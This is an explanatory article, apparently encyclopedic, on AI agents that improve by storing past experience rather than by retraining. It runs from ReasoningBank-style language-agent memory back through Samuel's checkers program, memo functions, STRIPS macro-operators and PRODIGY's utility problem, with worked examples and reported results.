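# AI agents that learn from stored experience without retraining: from macro-operators and case-based reasoning to language agents

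## What it means for an agent to learn without retraining

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal and observes the results as it goes. In most current agents, a large language model reads a description of the task and of what has happened so far, then chooses the next action, such as a click, command or message. The model is fixed after training, but the agent can still improve if it saves a record of past tasks and consults it during later ones. Programs have learned in this way since at least 1959, but most of the research is recent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 218 articles on agent memory from 2023 to 2025 for *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*.

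*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares one such agent with and without stored notes, keeping everything else the same. In one example, the agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a web shop. Without notes, it checks only the table of recent orders and gets the answer wrong. With notes from earlier tasks in its instructions, the same model opens the full order history and gets it right.

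The store of notes starts empty, and tasks arrive one at a time. After each task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and judges, without an answer key, whether it succeeded. The system then writes several short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body, drawing strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. Before the next task, it adds the most relevant notes to the model's instructions. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 41.7% to 46.3%.

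Gains of this size are easy to misread. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated two memory methods with repeated runs and shuffled tasks. They found that the learning loop can amplify the noise already present in agent tests, and that improvement depends heavily on task order. A benchmark's default order often acts as a hidden curriculum.

A correct note can also do harm. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a retail agent with ReasoningBank notes. A customer asked it to change an address and then change it back. One note stated, accurately, that the items in a pending order can be modified only once. The agent inferred that other details, such as the address, could change any number of times. It made the second address change and failed a task it had passed without memory.

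### Weights, context window and retrieval

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers it learns in training. In the language agents described here, those weights stay fixed. Anything else the model takes into account must fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. That text is gone when the session ends. Bhat (2026), in *Build agents that remember your users*, a guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a shopping assistant that learns a customer's size and budget but has lost both by the next visit.

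*Levels of AI Memory* (Floyd, Leake and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in formulas. A program without memory computes each output from the current input alone, y = f(x). A program with session memory also uses earlier inputs from the same session. Long-term memory adds a persistent store L, so that y = f(x, L). In this notation, learning without retraining means that f stays the same while L grows. Floyd and colleagues argue that feeding in every past input instead would fail because the inputs become too numerous to manage over a system's lifetime and most are irrelevant to the present task.

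The store is built from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of the observations, actions and outcome of one attempt at a task. Many systems condense trajectories because they are long and full of irrelevant detail. Synapse, an earlier system, stores them as they are. In the WebArena test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 42.1%, less than two percentage points above the agent with no memory.

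Retrieval is the choice of which stored items to use for the current task. Language agents commonly do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each stored item becomes a point in space, and the system converts the new task in the same way and looks for the nearest points.

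A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, which is a·b / (|a||b|). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the new task "When did I first buy something here?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3). An old task about the total of a past order has (0.9, 0.1), and one about renaming a code repository has (0.1, 0.9). Their cosines with the new task are about 0.97 and 0.45, so the system fetches the notes from the old shopping task. The calculation finds texts about similar things, but it doesn't check whether the notes are true or will help.

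### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Agent builders took their terms for the kinds of memory an agent stores from psychology. Episodic memory holds records of particular past events or attempts. Semantic memory holds facts and concepts, without the occasion on which they were learned. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates all three with a customer-service agent that handles returns. Each past request is an episodic record, the rule that damaged goods qualify for express replacement within seven days is semantic, and a script for processing a return is procedural.

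The first two terms were first paired in a chapter that the psychologist Endel Tulving published in 1972. In 1987, Tulving traced the chapter to a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where three papers on language used the new term "semantic memory". The papers did not seem to concern the kind of memory that psychologists had been studying since the 1880s, so that older kind now needed a name. "Event memory" was taken, so Tulving arrived at "episodic memory" by adapting "nonepisodic memory", a term from a book by S. Munsat. Tulving called the distinction "not at all original" and regarded the two forms as interdependent from the beginning, as Renoult and Rugg (2020) point out in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*.

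The concept of procedural memory comes from the study of amnesia. The patient H.M., who forgot events soon after they happened, improved over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having done the task before. In a study Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980, eight patients with amnesia and six other people read mirror-reversed words on three consecutive days and again after 13 weeks. According to *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, a review of this literature, everyone got faster, even on words that had not come up before.

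*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the usual reading of H.M.'s case, that skill survives without knowledge of facts, because H.M. was given spoken instructions again every time and used them. This objection matters for the analogy with machines because a language agent's procedural memory is mostly written instructions that the model reads before it acts. Those instructions resemble what the experimenters told H.M. more than what he retained.

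The agent literature uses memory terms loosely. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classifies knowledge of "how to do things" as episodic memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) credits Tulving with a four-way split that includes working and procedural memory, although his 1972 chapter proposed only two kinds. Tulving's semantic memory included rules and algorithms for manipulating symbols, so much of what agent builders now call procedural would have counted as semantic in 1972.

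Routines that an agent extracts from its own trajectories are hard to classify under any scheme. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, call them boundary cases because they derive from episodes but encode how to act, and classify them by function. This is the most workable rule. Under it, a saved trajectory is episodic, while the ReasoningBank notes, which contain advice on how to proceed, are procedural.

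### Five questions about any store of experience

Whether a system works depends more on five decisions than on its label. Every designer has to make these decisions, whether the store holds checkers positions or advice in English.

1. What does the system store? It may keep whole trajectories or something it has made from them: a robot's plan saved as a single action, as in STRIPS; a solved problem for later adaptation, as in CHEF and Memento; or a lesson in ordinary language, as in Reflexion, ExpeL and ACE.
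2. How does it generalise? The record of one customer's order is useless for the next customer until something removes the particulars. Removing too few leaves an item that never applies again, and removing too many leaves one that applies where it should not.
3. How does it find the item again? Exact matching is safe and rarely succeeds. Embeddings nearly always return something, and Huang and colleagues warn that irrelevant results add noise that can make the agent worse.
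4. What does it cost? Storage is usually the smallest item on the bill. Searching takes time, retrieved text takes up room in the context window, and writing notes takes extra calls to the model. The fair comparison is a no-memory baseline: the same agent on the same tasks with its stored experience removed.
5. How does a wrong entry get out? ReasoningBank, in the published version, only ever adds notes, and the model that judges the attempts can be mistaken. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one remedy, a log that ties each memory to the session that wrote it and lets developers roll changes back. Somebody still has to notice the error.

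### The boundary with training

Past experience can also improve an agent by changing its weights. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a finished model on new examples, which may be records of its own successful work. Experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, keeps past steps in a buffer and repeatedly trains the network on samples from it. The buffer's purpose is to supply training data, though Leung and colleagues list experience replay under episodic memory. Developers can delete the buffer after training without changing the network's behavior, whereas deleting ReasoningBank's notes would erase what the agent had learned from experience.

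Knowledge in the weights needs no search and takes up no room in the context window, but changing weights takes a lot of computation and, as Huang and colleagues note, can overwrite or distort what the model learned earlier. An external store preserves each entry in its original form, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Some methods move the content of a note into the weights by training a model to behave as though a particular instruction were always present.

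Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, does not quite count as this kind of learning. The search works in the same way, but the model typically does not add its own experience to the collection, so it does not learn from doing more tasks.

The older symbolic systems have no weights. Their programmers wrote a problem solver that stays fixed while its store of rules, plans or cases grows. In the notation of Floyd and colleagues, this is the same arrangement with a hand-written f instead of a trained one.

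### Samuel's checkers program and Michie's memo functions

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 that learned in two ways, one without retraining, which Samuel called rote learning, and one with it.

The program chose a move by looking ahead, normally at least three moves, and scoring the boards it could reach with a weighted sum of four features, of which the advantage in pieces counted most. It then worked backward, assuming each side would pick its best option, to find a move to play and a score for the current position that reflected the whole search. Rote learning saved the position with that score. If a search in a later game reached the same position three moves ahead, the program could use the stored score, which already reflected three further moves, and so in effect look six moves ahead. It saved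 the new result too, so later games could build on it.

Looking up a saved score took 2.3 milliseconds and scoring a board afresh took 2.4, so the benefit of saving scores was greater search depth, with practically no extra time per position.

Some early attempts failed because their stored scores did not distinguish near wins from distant ones. In checkers, two kings against one is almost always a won position. If a program has stored every such position as a win, all its moves lead to a win, and it may wander among them without ever finishing the game. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly each time the program passed it back one move, so that nearer wins scored higher than distant ones.

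The program barely generalised beyond rewriting every board as if Black were to move, which nearly halved the number of entries, and treating reflections of an all-king board as the same position. It sorted boards by features such as the number of pieces so that it could find them again, and kept them on magnetic tape in the order they were likely to come up in a game.

The program also gave each entry an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the entry. It deleted entries whose age passed a fixed limit. This rule depended only on use, so a misleading position that came up often would have stayed, although a later search could update its score.

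With about 53,000 positions stored on tape, Samuel's checkers program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game had hardly improved, because there are too many possible middle-game positions for the same one to recur often. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play a significantly better middle game.

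Samuel's second method adjusted the coefficients of the program's scoring formula after each move instead of storing positions, which makes it an ancestor of weight training. Its memory needs stayed constant however much it played. Its strengths were nearly the reverse of rote learning's: it played the middle game well but the opening weakly, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Combining the methods was difficult because every change to the formula made the saved scores out of date. Samuel considered it impractical to correct them each time and suggested delaying most of the rote learning until the formula had stabilized.

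*“Memo” Functions and Machine Learning* (Michie, 1968) made rote learning a general facility of a programming language. Popplestone (1998), summarizing the article, quotes its central idea that a function has a "rule part", the procedure that computes it, and a "rote part", a table of known answers. When a program calls the function, the machine checks the table first. If the answer is missing, it applies the rule and adds the result to the table.

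Michie's example was the factorial function, with a table limited to 100 entries. The programmer adds the table with one line and doesn't change the rule, which multiplies n by the factorial of n − 1. Computing the factorial of 10 therefore also fills in the smaller values. A later request for the factorial of 12 needs only two more multiplications.

Michie also raised the possibility that the rule might modify itself to agree better with the table, which would have made memo functions a form of training. In the basic version, the rule never changes, and the table has results only for the exact inputs already stored in it. That is enough for factorials, but a robot that has planned a route from one room to another needs the plan to work for other rooms too.

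## STRIPS: saving a robot's plan as a single action

According to *Shakey the Robot*, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on such a robot, named Shakey, from 1966 through 1972. Shakey had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and it moved among seven rooms joined by eight doors. Its planning program was STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave STRIPS a way to save a finished plan in general form and reuse it as a single action. They called the saved plan a MACROP, and the usual term today is macro-operator.

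### How STRIPS describes an action

STRIPS models the world as a list of logical statements, about 160 for a typical state of Shakey's rooms. It describes each action by the preconditions that must be true before the action can happen, a delete list of statements that the action removes from the model, and an add list of statements that it puts in. All other statements stay the same.

| | GOTHRU(d, r1, r2) | PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2) |
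|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | Push object b through door d from r1 to r2 |
| Preconditions | Robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1; b in r1; d connects r1 and r2 |
| Delete list | Robot's old room | Old rooms of robot and b |
| Add list | Robot in r2 | Robot in r2; b in r2 |

The lower-case letters are parameters, which STRIPS fills with particular doors, rooms and objects.

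In the example that Fikes and colleagues use throughout their paper, the robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in the adjacent room R2, and door D1 connects the two. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof go through, and finds that PUSHTHRU could put BOX1 in R1. That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so "robot in R2" becomes a subgoal. GOTHRU can achieve it, and its own preconditions already hold. The plan is therefore:

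1. GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
2. PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

### How constants become parameters

This plan fetches one box through one door, so it is hardly worth saving as it stands. Fikes and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of replacing each constant with a parameter, using the same parameter wherever the same constant appears, for two reasons. First, some constants have to stay. If the robot's only pushing action worked solely from R2 to R1, a plan for arbitrary rooms would fail. Second, the simple replacement can make the plan too narrow. Here it would require the robot to bring the box back to the robot's starting room, although neither action depends on that.

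STRIPS instead begins with a version that is far too loose. Every mention of a room, door or box in the plan's starting conditions gets a parameter of its own, even where two mentions referred to the same thing. It then repeats, step by step, the proofs that each action's preconditions held. Wherever a proof goes through only if two parameters are equal, STRIPS merges them. The proof for PUSHTHRU requires the robot and the box to be in one room, so the room the robot enters and the room that holds the box become the same parameter. Nothing in the proofs ties the robot's starting room to the box's destination. The result is:

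1. GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2)
2. PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)

The robot can now enter a neighbouring room and push any box there into a third room or back into the room where the robot started. It could learn this from one example because the proofs distinguish the conditions the plan depended on from details specific to that example.

The method can still overgeneralize. If a plan pushes one box to one place and a second box to another, STRIPS can fill both box parameters in the general version with the same box, which would then appear to end up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by attaching a condition to the result of the first push, so that it still holds after the second push only if the boxes are different.

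### The triangle table

STRIPS stores the general plan in a triangle table, which records where each action gets the facts it needs. Here is the table for the box plan in plain words:

| | True before the plan starts | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: needed for GOTHRU | Robot in r1; d1 connects r1 and r2 | | |
| Row 2: needed for PUSHTHRU | b in r2; d2 connects r2 and r3 | Robot in r2 | |
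| Row 3: true at the end | | | Robot in r3; b in r3 |

Reading down a column shows how long an action's effects last. GOTHRU adds "robot in r2", which PUSHTHRU needs and then deletes, so that fact is missing from row 3. In longer plans, a row also contains facts that are true at that point but that its action doesn't need, so STRIPS marks the facts the action requires.

A kernel is a rectangular part of the table that shows whether the rest of the plan can run. The kernel for step i contains row i and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of step i's column. If every marked fact in the kernel is true, the plan can run from step i to the end. Facts further to the right don't need to be true yet, because step i and the steps after it will supply them.

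In the box plan, the kernel for step 2 contains "b in r2", "d2 connects r2 and r3" and "robot in r2". If the robot is already in the room with the box, all three hold and it can start pushing at once. The kernel for step 1 is the whole left-hand column, which gives the preconditions of the complete plan.

The same table lets STRIPS reuse parts of a plan. A plan of n steps has 2^n − 1 subsequences, or 127 for seven steps, and STRIPS can extract most of the ones that make sense. It finds the first row that contains the goal facts and drops the later steps. Then it scans the columns from right to left and deletes any step whose effects aren't needed for the goal or by a remaining step. Deleting a step also removes its requirements, which may make an earlier step unnecessary. In one example from the 1972 paper, the goal is two of the facts that a seven-step plan produces, and STRIPS keeps only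 steps 2, 5 and 6.

### Recovery when execution goes wrong

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a second program, PLANEX, which uses the tables while the robot carries out its plan. Robots slip, misjudge distances and run into things missing from their models. Making a new plan after every action would have been too slow, so PLANEX checks the kernels instead. It begins with the last row, which describes the goal, and works backward until it finds a kernel that is true. It runs the next action from that point and checks again. It therefore retries failed actions and skips steps that have become unnecessary. If no kernel is true, STRIPS has to plan again.

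PLANEX uses the general plan even on the task that produced it. It fixes only the parameters that the goal determines, here the box and its destination, and leaves the robot's starting room and the doors unspecified. This helped in an experiment with Shakey, when a box blocked the door between two rooms that the robot was supposed to cross. PLANEX assigned different values to the open parameters and sent the robot to its destination through a fourth room, without new planning.

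### What saved plans did for planning time

Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five tasks in a row, once with saved plans and once without. Times are in minutes and seconds on a PDP-10 computer and include generalising each plan. Nodes are the points in the planner's search tree.

| Task | Time without saved plans | Time with saved plans | Nodes without | Nodes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Push two boxes together, then enter the next room | 3:05 | 3:05 | 10 | 10 |
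| 2. Do the same with other boxes, starting one room away | 9:42 | 3:54 | 33 | 9 |
| 3. Cross a room and open a closed door into a third | 7:03 | 6:34 | 22 | 14 |
| 4. Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 | 51 | 9 |
| 5. Open a door on the way to a fourth room, then push together two pairs of boxes | Unsolved | 9:13 | Unsolved | 14 |

On task 5, STRIPS joined the whole plans from tasks 3 and 4, in that order, into an 11-step plan. The plan from task 4 had pushed three boxes into one group, but its general form also covered two separate pairs of boxes. In a further series of eight tasks, STRIPS built up to a 19-step plan that fetched three boxes from three rooms and pushed them together.

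These results show that saved plans can bring longer tasks within reach. They are little guide to the average benefit, because Fikes and colleagues designed the five tasks to demonstrate different kinds of reuse and closed doors to direct the planner towards the relevant rooms. They deliberately built in the kind of hidden curriculum that Ye and colleagues found in the default order of today's agent benchmarks. Reuse saved only 29 seconds on task 3, where the saved plan fitted least well. Generalising also took time, accounting for 3:24 of the 9:13 on task 5.

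STRIPS also had a limited way to forget. It deleted a saved plan when a longer one contained all of it, so only two of the five plans survived. Fikes and colleagues warned that any system that learns plans must forget some of them or be swamped. They suggested discarding rarely used plans but did not test this idea.

### The cost of an extra choice

Macro-operators can swamp a planner because each one adds another choice at every point in the search. Suppose a planner has 5 actions, the shortest solution takes 8 steps, and the planner searches blindly. It faces 5^8 = 390,625 possible eight-step sequences. Adding one macro-operator that performs four steps gives the planner 6 choices at every point.

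- If using the macro-operator twice solves the task, the solution is 2 choices long, and there are only 6^2 = 36 sequences of that length.
- If it replaces half of the solution, the planner needs it once plus four ordinary actions. That makes 6^5 = 7,776 sequences, still a saving of about 98%.
- If it is useless for this task, the solution is still 8 steps long and the number of sequences rises to 6^8 = 1,679,616, more than four times the original figure.

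A library can enlarge the search even when it contains a useful macro-operator. If one macro-operator replaces half of the solution and the others don't help, a library of eight gives the planner 13 choices at each step and 13^5 = 371,293 possible sequences, slightly fewer than with no library. A ninth raises the number to 14^5 = 537,824, so the planner would have fewer sequences to search without the library.

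The effect on STRIPS is smaller than this because the planner considers only actions whose add lists seem relevant to its current goal. But a saved plan has an add list for each of its steps, so a single table can give the planner several extra options. Checking whether they apply also takes time. This is an early form of what researchers later called the utility problem, in which storing, searching and applying learned knowledge can use more time and memory than the knowledge saves.

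### Korf's tables and Iba's filters

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, objected that the STRIPS plans reduced search without eliminating it, and that nobody knew which training problems would produce a good set. Korf instead proposed computing a complete set in advance. The main test was Rubik's Cube, which is hard to solve one piece at a time because placing a new piece usually means moving pieces that are already right. Scoring positions by how solved they look doesn't help either. Korf tried four such scores on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, and none correlated positively with closeness to the solution.

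Each of Korf's macro-operators puts one more piece in place. It may move pieces that were already placed, but it puts them back by the end. The macro-operators are stored in a table with a column for each piece and a row for each position where that piece might be. In the Eight Puzzle, for example, eight tiles slide in a frame with one gap. Suppose the gap is in the centre and tile 1, which belongs in the top left corner, is at the top middle. The table entry is right, down, left, up, where each word is the direction in which a tile slides into the gap. The third move puts tile 1 in its corner, and the fourth returns the gap to the centre. The program then looks up tile 2 and continues through the remaining tiles in the same way, without searching.

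The tables stay small because a puzzle with n pieces, each of which can be in k places, needs at most kn entries to cover up to k^n positions. For the standard Rubik's Cube, 238 macro-operators cover about 4 × 10^19 positions. Korf's program learned them in under 15 minutes of computer time by searching from the solved state. Its solutions averaged 86.38 moves, compared with 125 in an informal survey of ten people who could solve the cube. These solutions are not the shortest possible, and Korf (1997) gives 50 to 100 moves as typical of this kind of strategy.

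The method works only if the pieces can be ordered so that the effect of every move on a piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. A table also works for only one goal and one size of puzzle, so entries for the Eight Puzzle don't help with the Fifteen Puzzle.

*A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) returned to learning during problem solving and focused on which macro-operators to discard. Its program, MACLEARN, scores each position and always continues from the most promising one. When the score along a path dips between two peaks, the program proposes the moves from one peak to the other as a macro-operator, so that later searches can cross the dip in one step.

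Two filters limit the collection. A static filter rejects proposed macro-operators that are duplicates or exceed a set length before the program stores them. In peg solitaire, where each jump removes a peg and the aim is to leave only one, it also rejects sequences that leave their pegs in separate groups. A dynamic filter, which Iba ran by hand after training, deletes macro-operators that have never appeared in a solution. Like the aging rule in Samuel's checkers program, it selects stored items by their use.

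In Iba's experiments, macro-operators both helped and hindered search. MACLEARN could not solve the three hardest peg puzzles without them, but solved all three after practice on easier ones. On one of the easier puzzles, though, macro-operators kept from the previous puzzle raised the solving time from 15 seconds to 179. The dynamic filter then removed 15 of the 26 macro-operators, and on a second pass every puzzle took less time than it had without any. MACLEARN now solved the full puzzle, which starts with 32 pegs and needs 31 jumps, in seven steps. The static filter also mattered. In a comparison of five versions, only the two that tested for separate groups led to a solution of the full puzzle.

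Unlike Korf's tables, these macro-operators also worked on larger puzzles. A set learned on sliding-tile puzzles of up to 15 tiles solved a 24-tile puzzle without backtracking, as well as 20 random variations. However, Iba's method is not guaranteed to find a complete set.

### The 1972 ideas in a 2026 planner

Macro-operators remained in use in planning. In *Macro-FF*, Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2005) added learned macro-operators to a leading planner and reported much less search in complex domains whose structure the system could infer. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) return more directly to the STRIPS method in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. Their program, Moose, learns general rules from small solved problems and applies them to much larger ones.

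Moose relies on goal regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a goal to be true after it. If g is the set of facts in the goal and a is an action that adds at least one of them and deletes none, then

regr(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Regressing a goal over an action means removing from the goal whatever the action adds and putting in the action's preconditions. Suppose a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen, where there is also a dog. The plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, return and put it down. Regressing "cake in kitchen" over the last action gives "robot in kitchen" and "robot holding cake". The dog is left out because no action depends on it. Moose then replaces the cake and the kitchen with parameters, a step called lifting. This produces the rule that if the robot is holding an object at the place where the object belongs,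 it should put the object down. Repeating the process back through the plan gives three more rules, the last of which covers all four actions.

Each rule serves the same purpose as a kernel, since it states what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. Chen makes this connection in a blog post that reuses the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. Chen credits lifting and regression to that paper and notes that the formal definition of regression came later. Moose tries the rules with the fewest remaining actions first, much as PLANEX starts checking at the goal and works back.

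Chen and colleagues tested Moose on eight kinds of task, such as loading ferries and delivering packages, with 90 problems of each. It solved an average of 719.6 of the 720 problems, against 558 for LAMA, a leading general planner. On four kinds of task that involve numbers, it solved all 360 problems, against 262 for the best rival. The test problems were far larger than the training ones. For example, Moose learned its ferry rules from problems with at most two cars, and the rules worked with up to 974. LAMA's plans were shorter on three of the eight kinds of task.

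Chen and colleagues tested Moose under favourable conditions, choosing tasks that are easy to solve but hard to solve optimally and removing route-finding from two of them. Moose also learns by achieving goals one at a time, which fails when reaching one goal undoes another. To see how common that is, the researchers ran a one-goal-at-a-time procedure on planning problems from past competitions. Of the 1,184 attempts that finished, 590 gave a valid plan, but none of the 35 on block stacking did.

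Moose can also help a conventional planner look for the shortest plan. The planner then considers an action only if some learned rule would start with it. Out of 240 problems, the planner solved 154 without the rules and about 183 with them. Unlike a macro-operator, which adds an option at every step of the search, these rules remove options. Control rules do the same in PRODIGY, a problem solver that measured whether each rule it learned saved more time than it took to use.

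## PRODIGY: measuring whether a learned rule is worth keeping

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived PRODIGY, a planner built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, as a testbed for learning. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) recall in *Integrating Planning and Learning* that learning in a problem solver seemed meaningless unless it measurably improved performance. PRODIGY's first learning method was the subject of Minton's doctoral thesis, which became the 1988 book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*.

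PRODIGY describes actions much as STRIPS does and works backward from its goals. It makes four kinds of decision: which point in the search tree to continue from, which goal to pursue there, which action to use, and which objects to apply the action to. A control rule guides one of these decisions by selecting, rejecting or preferring an option. In the earlier example of 5 actions and an 8-step solution, rules that reject two actions at every step would cut the number of sequences from 390,625 to 3^8 = 6,561.

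### Turning a proof into a rule

PRODIGY gets its rules from explanation-based learning, in which a program uses what it already knows to prove that an example belongs to a category, then keeps only the conditions used in the proof.

Chaudhry and Holder illustrate the method with a cup in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*. The program starts with a definition of a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel, and with rules for these properties. For instance, an object is stable if it has a flat bottom, and liftable if it is light and has a handle. The program is given a red object that is light and has a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-pointing hollow. It proves that this object is a cup. The proof never uses the colour, so the new rule leaves it out. Under this rule, any light object with a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-pointing hollow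 is a cup. The original definitions already implied this, but the program can now check the visible features directly.

STRIPS used proofs in a similar way to decide which constants in a plan could become parameters. PRODIGY applies the idea to its own decisions, so the category might be "choices that fail" and the example might be a choice the system has just made.

*Learning by Experimentation* (Carbonell, 1987) describes PRODIGY making a telescope mirror from a glass blank, which needs both a polish and a coating of aluminium. If PRODIGY applies the coating first, it gets stuck, because it can't polish coated glass and has no action for removing the aluminium. It can prove that this order always fails, because the coating makes the glass reflective, a reflective surface can't be polished, and there is no other way to get polished glass. The proof doesn't depend on the particular blank,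 so it yields a general rule to polish an object before coating it whenever both goals are pending.

### From a solved problem to a candidate rule

After working on a problem, PRODIGY looks through its search record to find decisions worth explaining. Explaining every decision would take too long, so it uses rules of thumb to pick examples of four kinds.

| What PRODIGY explains | What the new rule does |
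|---|---|
| A choice led to a solution | Prefers that choice |
| A choice could not lead to a solution | Rejects that choice |
| A choice undid something already achieved | Prefers an alternative, such as a different order of goals |
| Every choice but one failed | Selects the remaining choice |

In block stacking, for example, a rejection rule makes the planner abandon any goal of putting a block on itself. When block X should end up on Y and Y on Z, a preference rule makes the planner put Y on Z first, because otherwise PRODIGY would have to take X off Y again.

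To build a rule, PRODIGY starts with a general definition, such as what it means for a choice to fail, and replaces its parts with the specific conditions used in the proof. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book, this produces the most general rule that keeps the structure of the proof.

The rules are usually long at first, so PRODIGY compresses them. It works out in advance any part whose answer is already certain, and simplifies the rest using facts about the domain. Zito-Wolf sees this reliance on domain knowledge as a possible weakness, since Minton didn't measure how much that knowledge contributed.

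### The utility problem

A correct rule can still slow the planner down, because PRODIGY has to test the rule's conditions at every decision where it might apply, even when they turn out to be false. Minton named this the utility problem and measured the value of a rule with a formula:

utility = average saving × frequency of application − average matching cost

The average saving is the search time the rule avoids when it applies. The frequency of application is the share of tests in which the rule's conditions hold. The average matching cost is the time one test takes.

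Suppose PRODIGY tests a rule at 1,000 decisions and each test takes 2 milliseconds, for a total of 2,000. The rule applies 30 times and saves 50 milliseconds each time, or 1,500 in all, so testing it takes 500 milliseconds more than the rule saves. In the formula, its utility is 50 × 0.03 − 2 = −0.5 milliseconds per test. If compression cut the test to 1 millisecond, the utility would be +0.5 and the rule would be worth keeping. Its utility would also change with a different mix of problems, because the rule would apply more or less often.

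When PRODIGY creates a rule, it compares the time spent matching the rule with the time the rule would have saved on the problem it came from, and drops the rule if matching takes longer. It then monitors the surviving rules as it solves more problems and discards any whose total matching time exceeds the estimated time saved. Typically, only about 20% of the generated rules remain. This test is stricter than Iba's dynamic filter, which ignored the time a macro-operator wasted.

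PRODIGY's weak point is its estimate of savings. Gratch and DeJong (1992) point out in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY measures a rule's saving on a single example and credits the rule with that amount every time it applies. PRODIGY also treats rules as independent, so two rules that would each avoid the same dead end can both receive credit for it, although the planner needs only one. Gratch and DeJong found that these shortcuts could leave PRODIGY with a set of rules that made it up to ten times slower than it was with no rules.

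Their own program, COMPOSER, keeps new rules inactive at first. While the planner works, COMPOSER records which parts of the search each rule would have avoided and how long its conditions took to test. It adopts a rule only when results from several problems show a benefit at a chosen confidence level, which was 90% in the experiments. It then discards the statistics for the remaining candidates, because a candidate's value depends on which rules are already in use. Training is slower because the planner spends time testing inactive rules without using them to reduce the search.

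Gratch and DeJong compared the methods in three domains, and COMPOSER outperformed PRODIGY's own test in all of them. In one domain, COMPOSER was right to adopt no rules, because the rules PRODIGY kept there made planning slower.

### How much time the rules saved

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot and objects between rooms, and scheduling work on machines. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems, then measured their utility on further problems, and finally attempted test problems of increasing difficulty. Zito-Wolf reports that the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. They also beat macro-operators in two of the three domains. Compressing the rules and measuring their utility were both critical to these results.

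More detailed results come from a later run on Minton's problem sets. *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) analyses the times for about 100 problems in each domain, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The table gives total seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets.

| Domain | No control rules | Learned rules | Hand-written rules |
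|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 2,182 (12) | 139 (0) | 46 (0) |
| Robot and rooms | 4,347 (18) | 292 (0) | 193 (0) |
| Scheduling | 4,391 (23) | 1,262 (6) | 948 (4) |

Here the learned rules cut total time by factors of about 16, 15 and 3.5, much more than Zito-Wolf's summary suggests. One likely reason is that a few very hard problems dominate the totals. In block stacking, the 12 problems that PRODIGY failed to solve without rules account for 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds. Hand-written rules were still three times as fast as the learned ones in block stacking, though the gap was much smaller in the other two domains.

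If control rules reduce the number of choices at every step, their advantage should grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Zito-Wolf could not find a clear exponential trend in Minton's data. The later figures show large gains on the hardest problems, but their full size is unknown because of the time limit.

The order of the training problems also helped. Minton arranged them by increasing difficulty because PRODIGY usually found better explanations for simple problems, and long or complicated ones led to rules that were too specific. Like the STRIPS experiments, these tests show what the method can do with a well-chosen curriculum. Zito-Wolf would have liked to see how much worse it did without one.

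### Why failures produced better rules

PRODIGY learned most of its useful rules from failed choices and conflicts between goals, and few from successes. This was surprising because earlier explanation-based systems had learned mainly from successful solutions.

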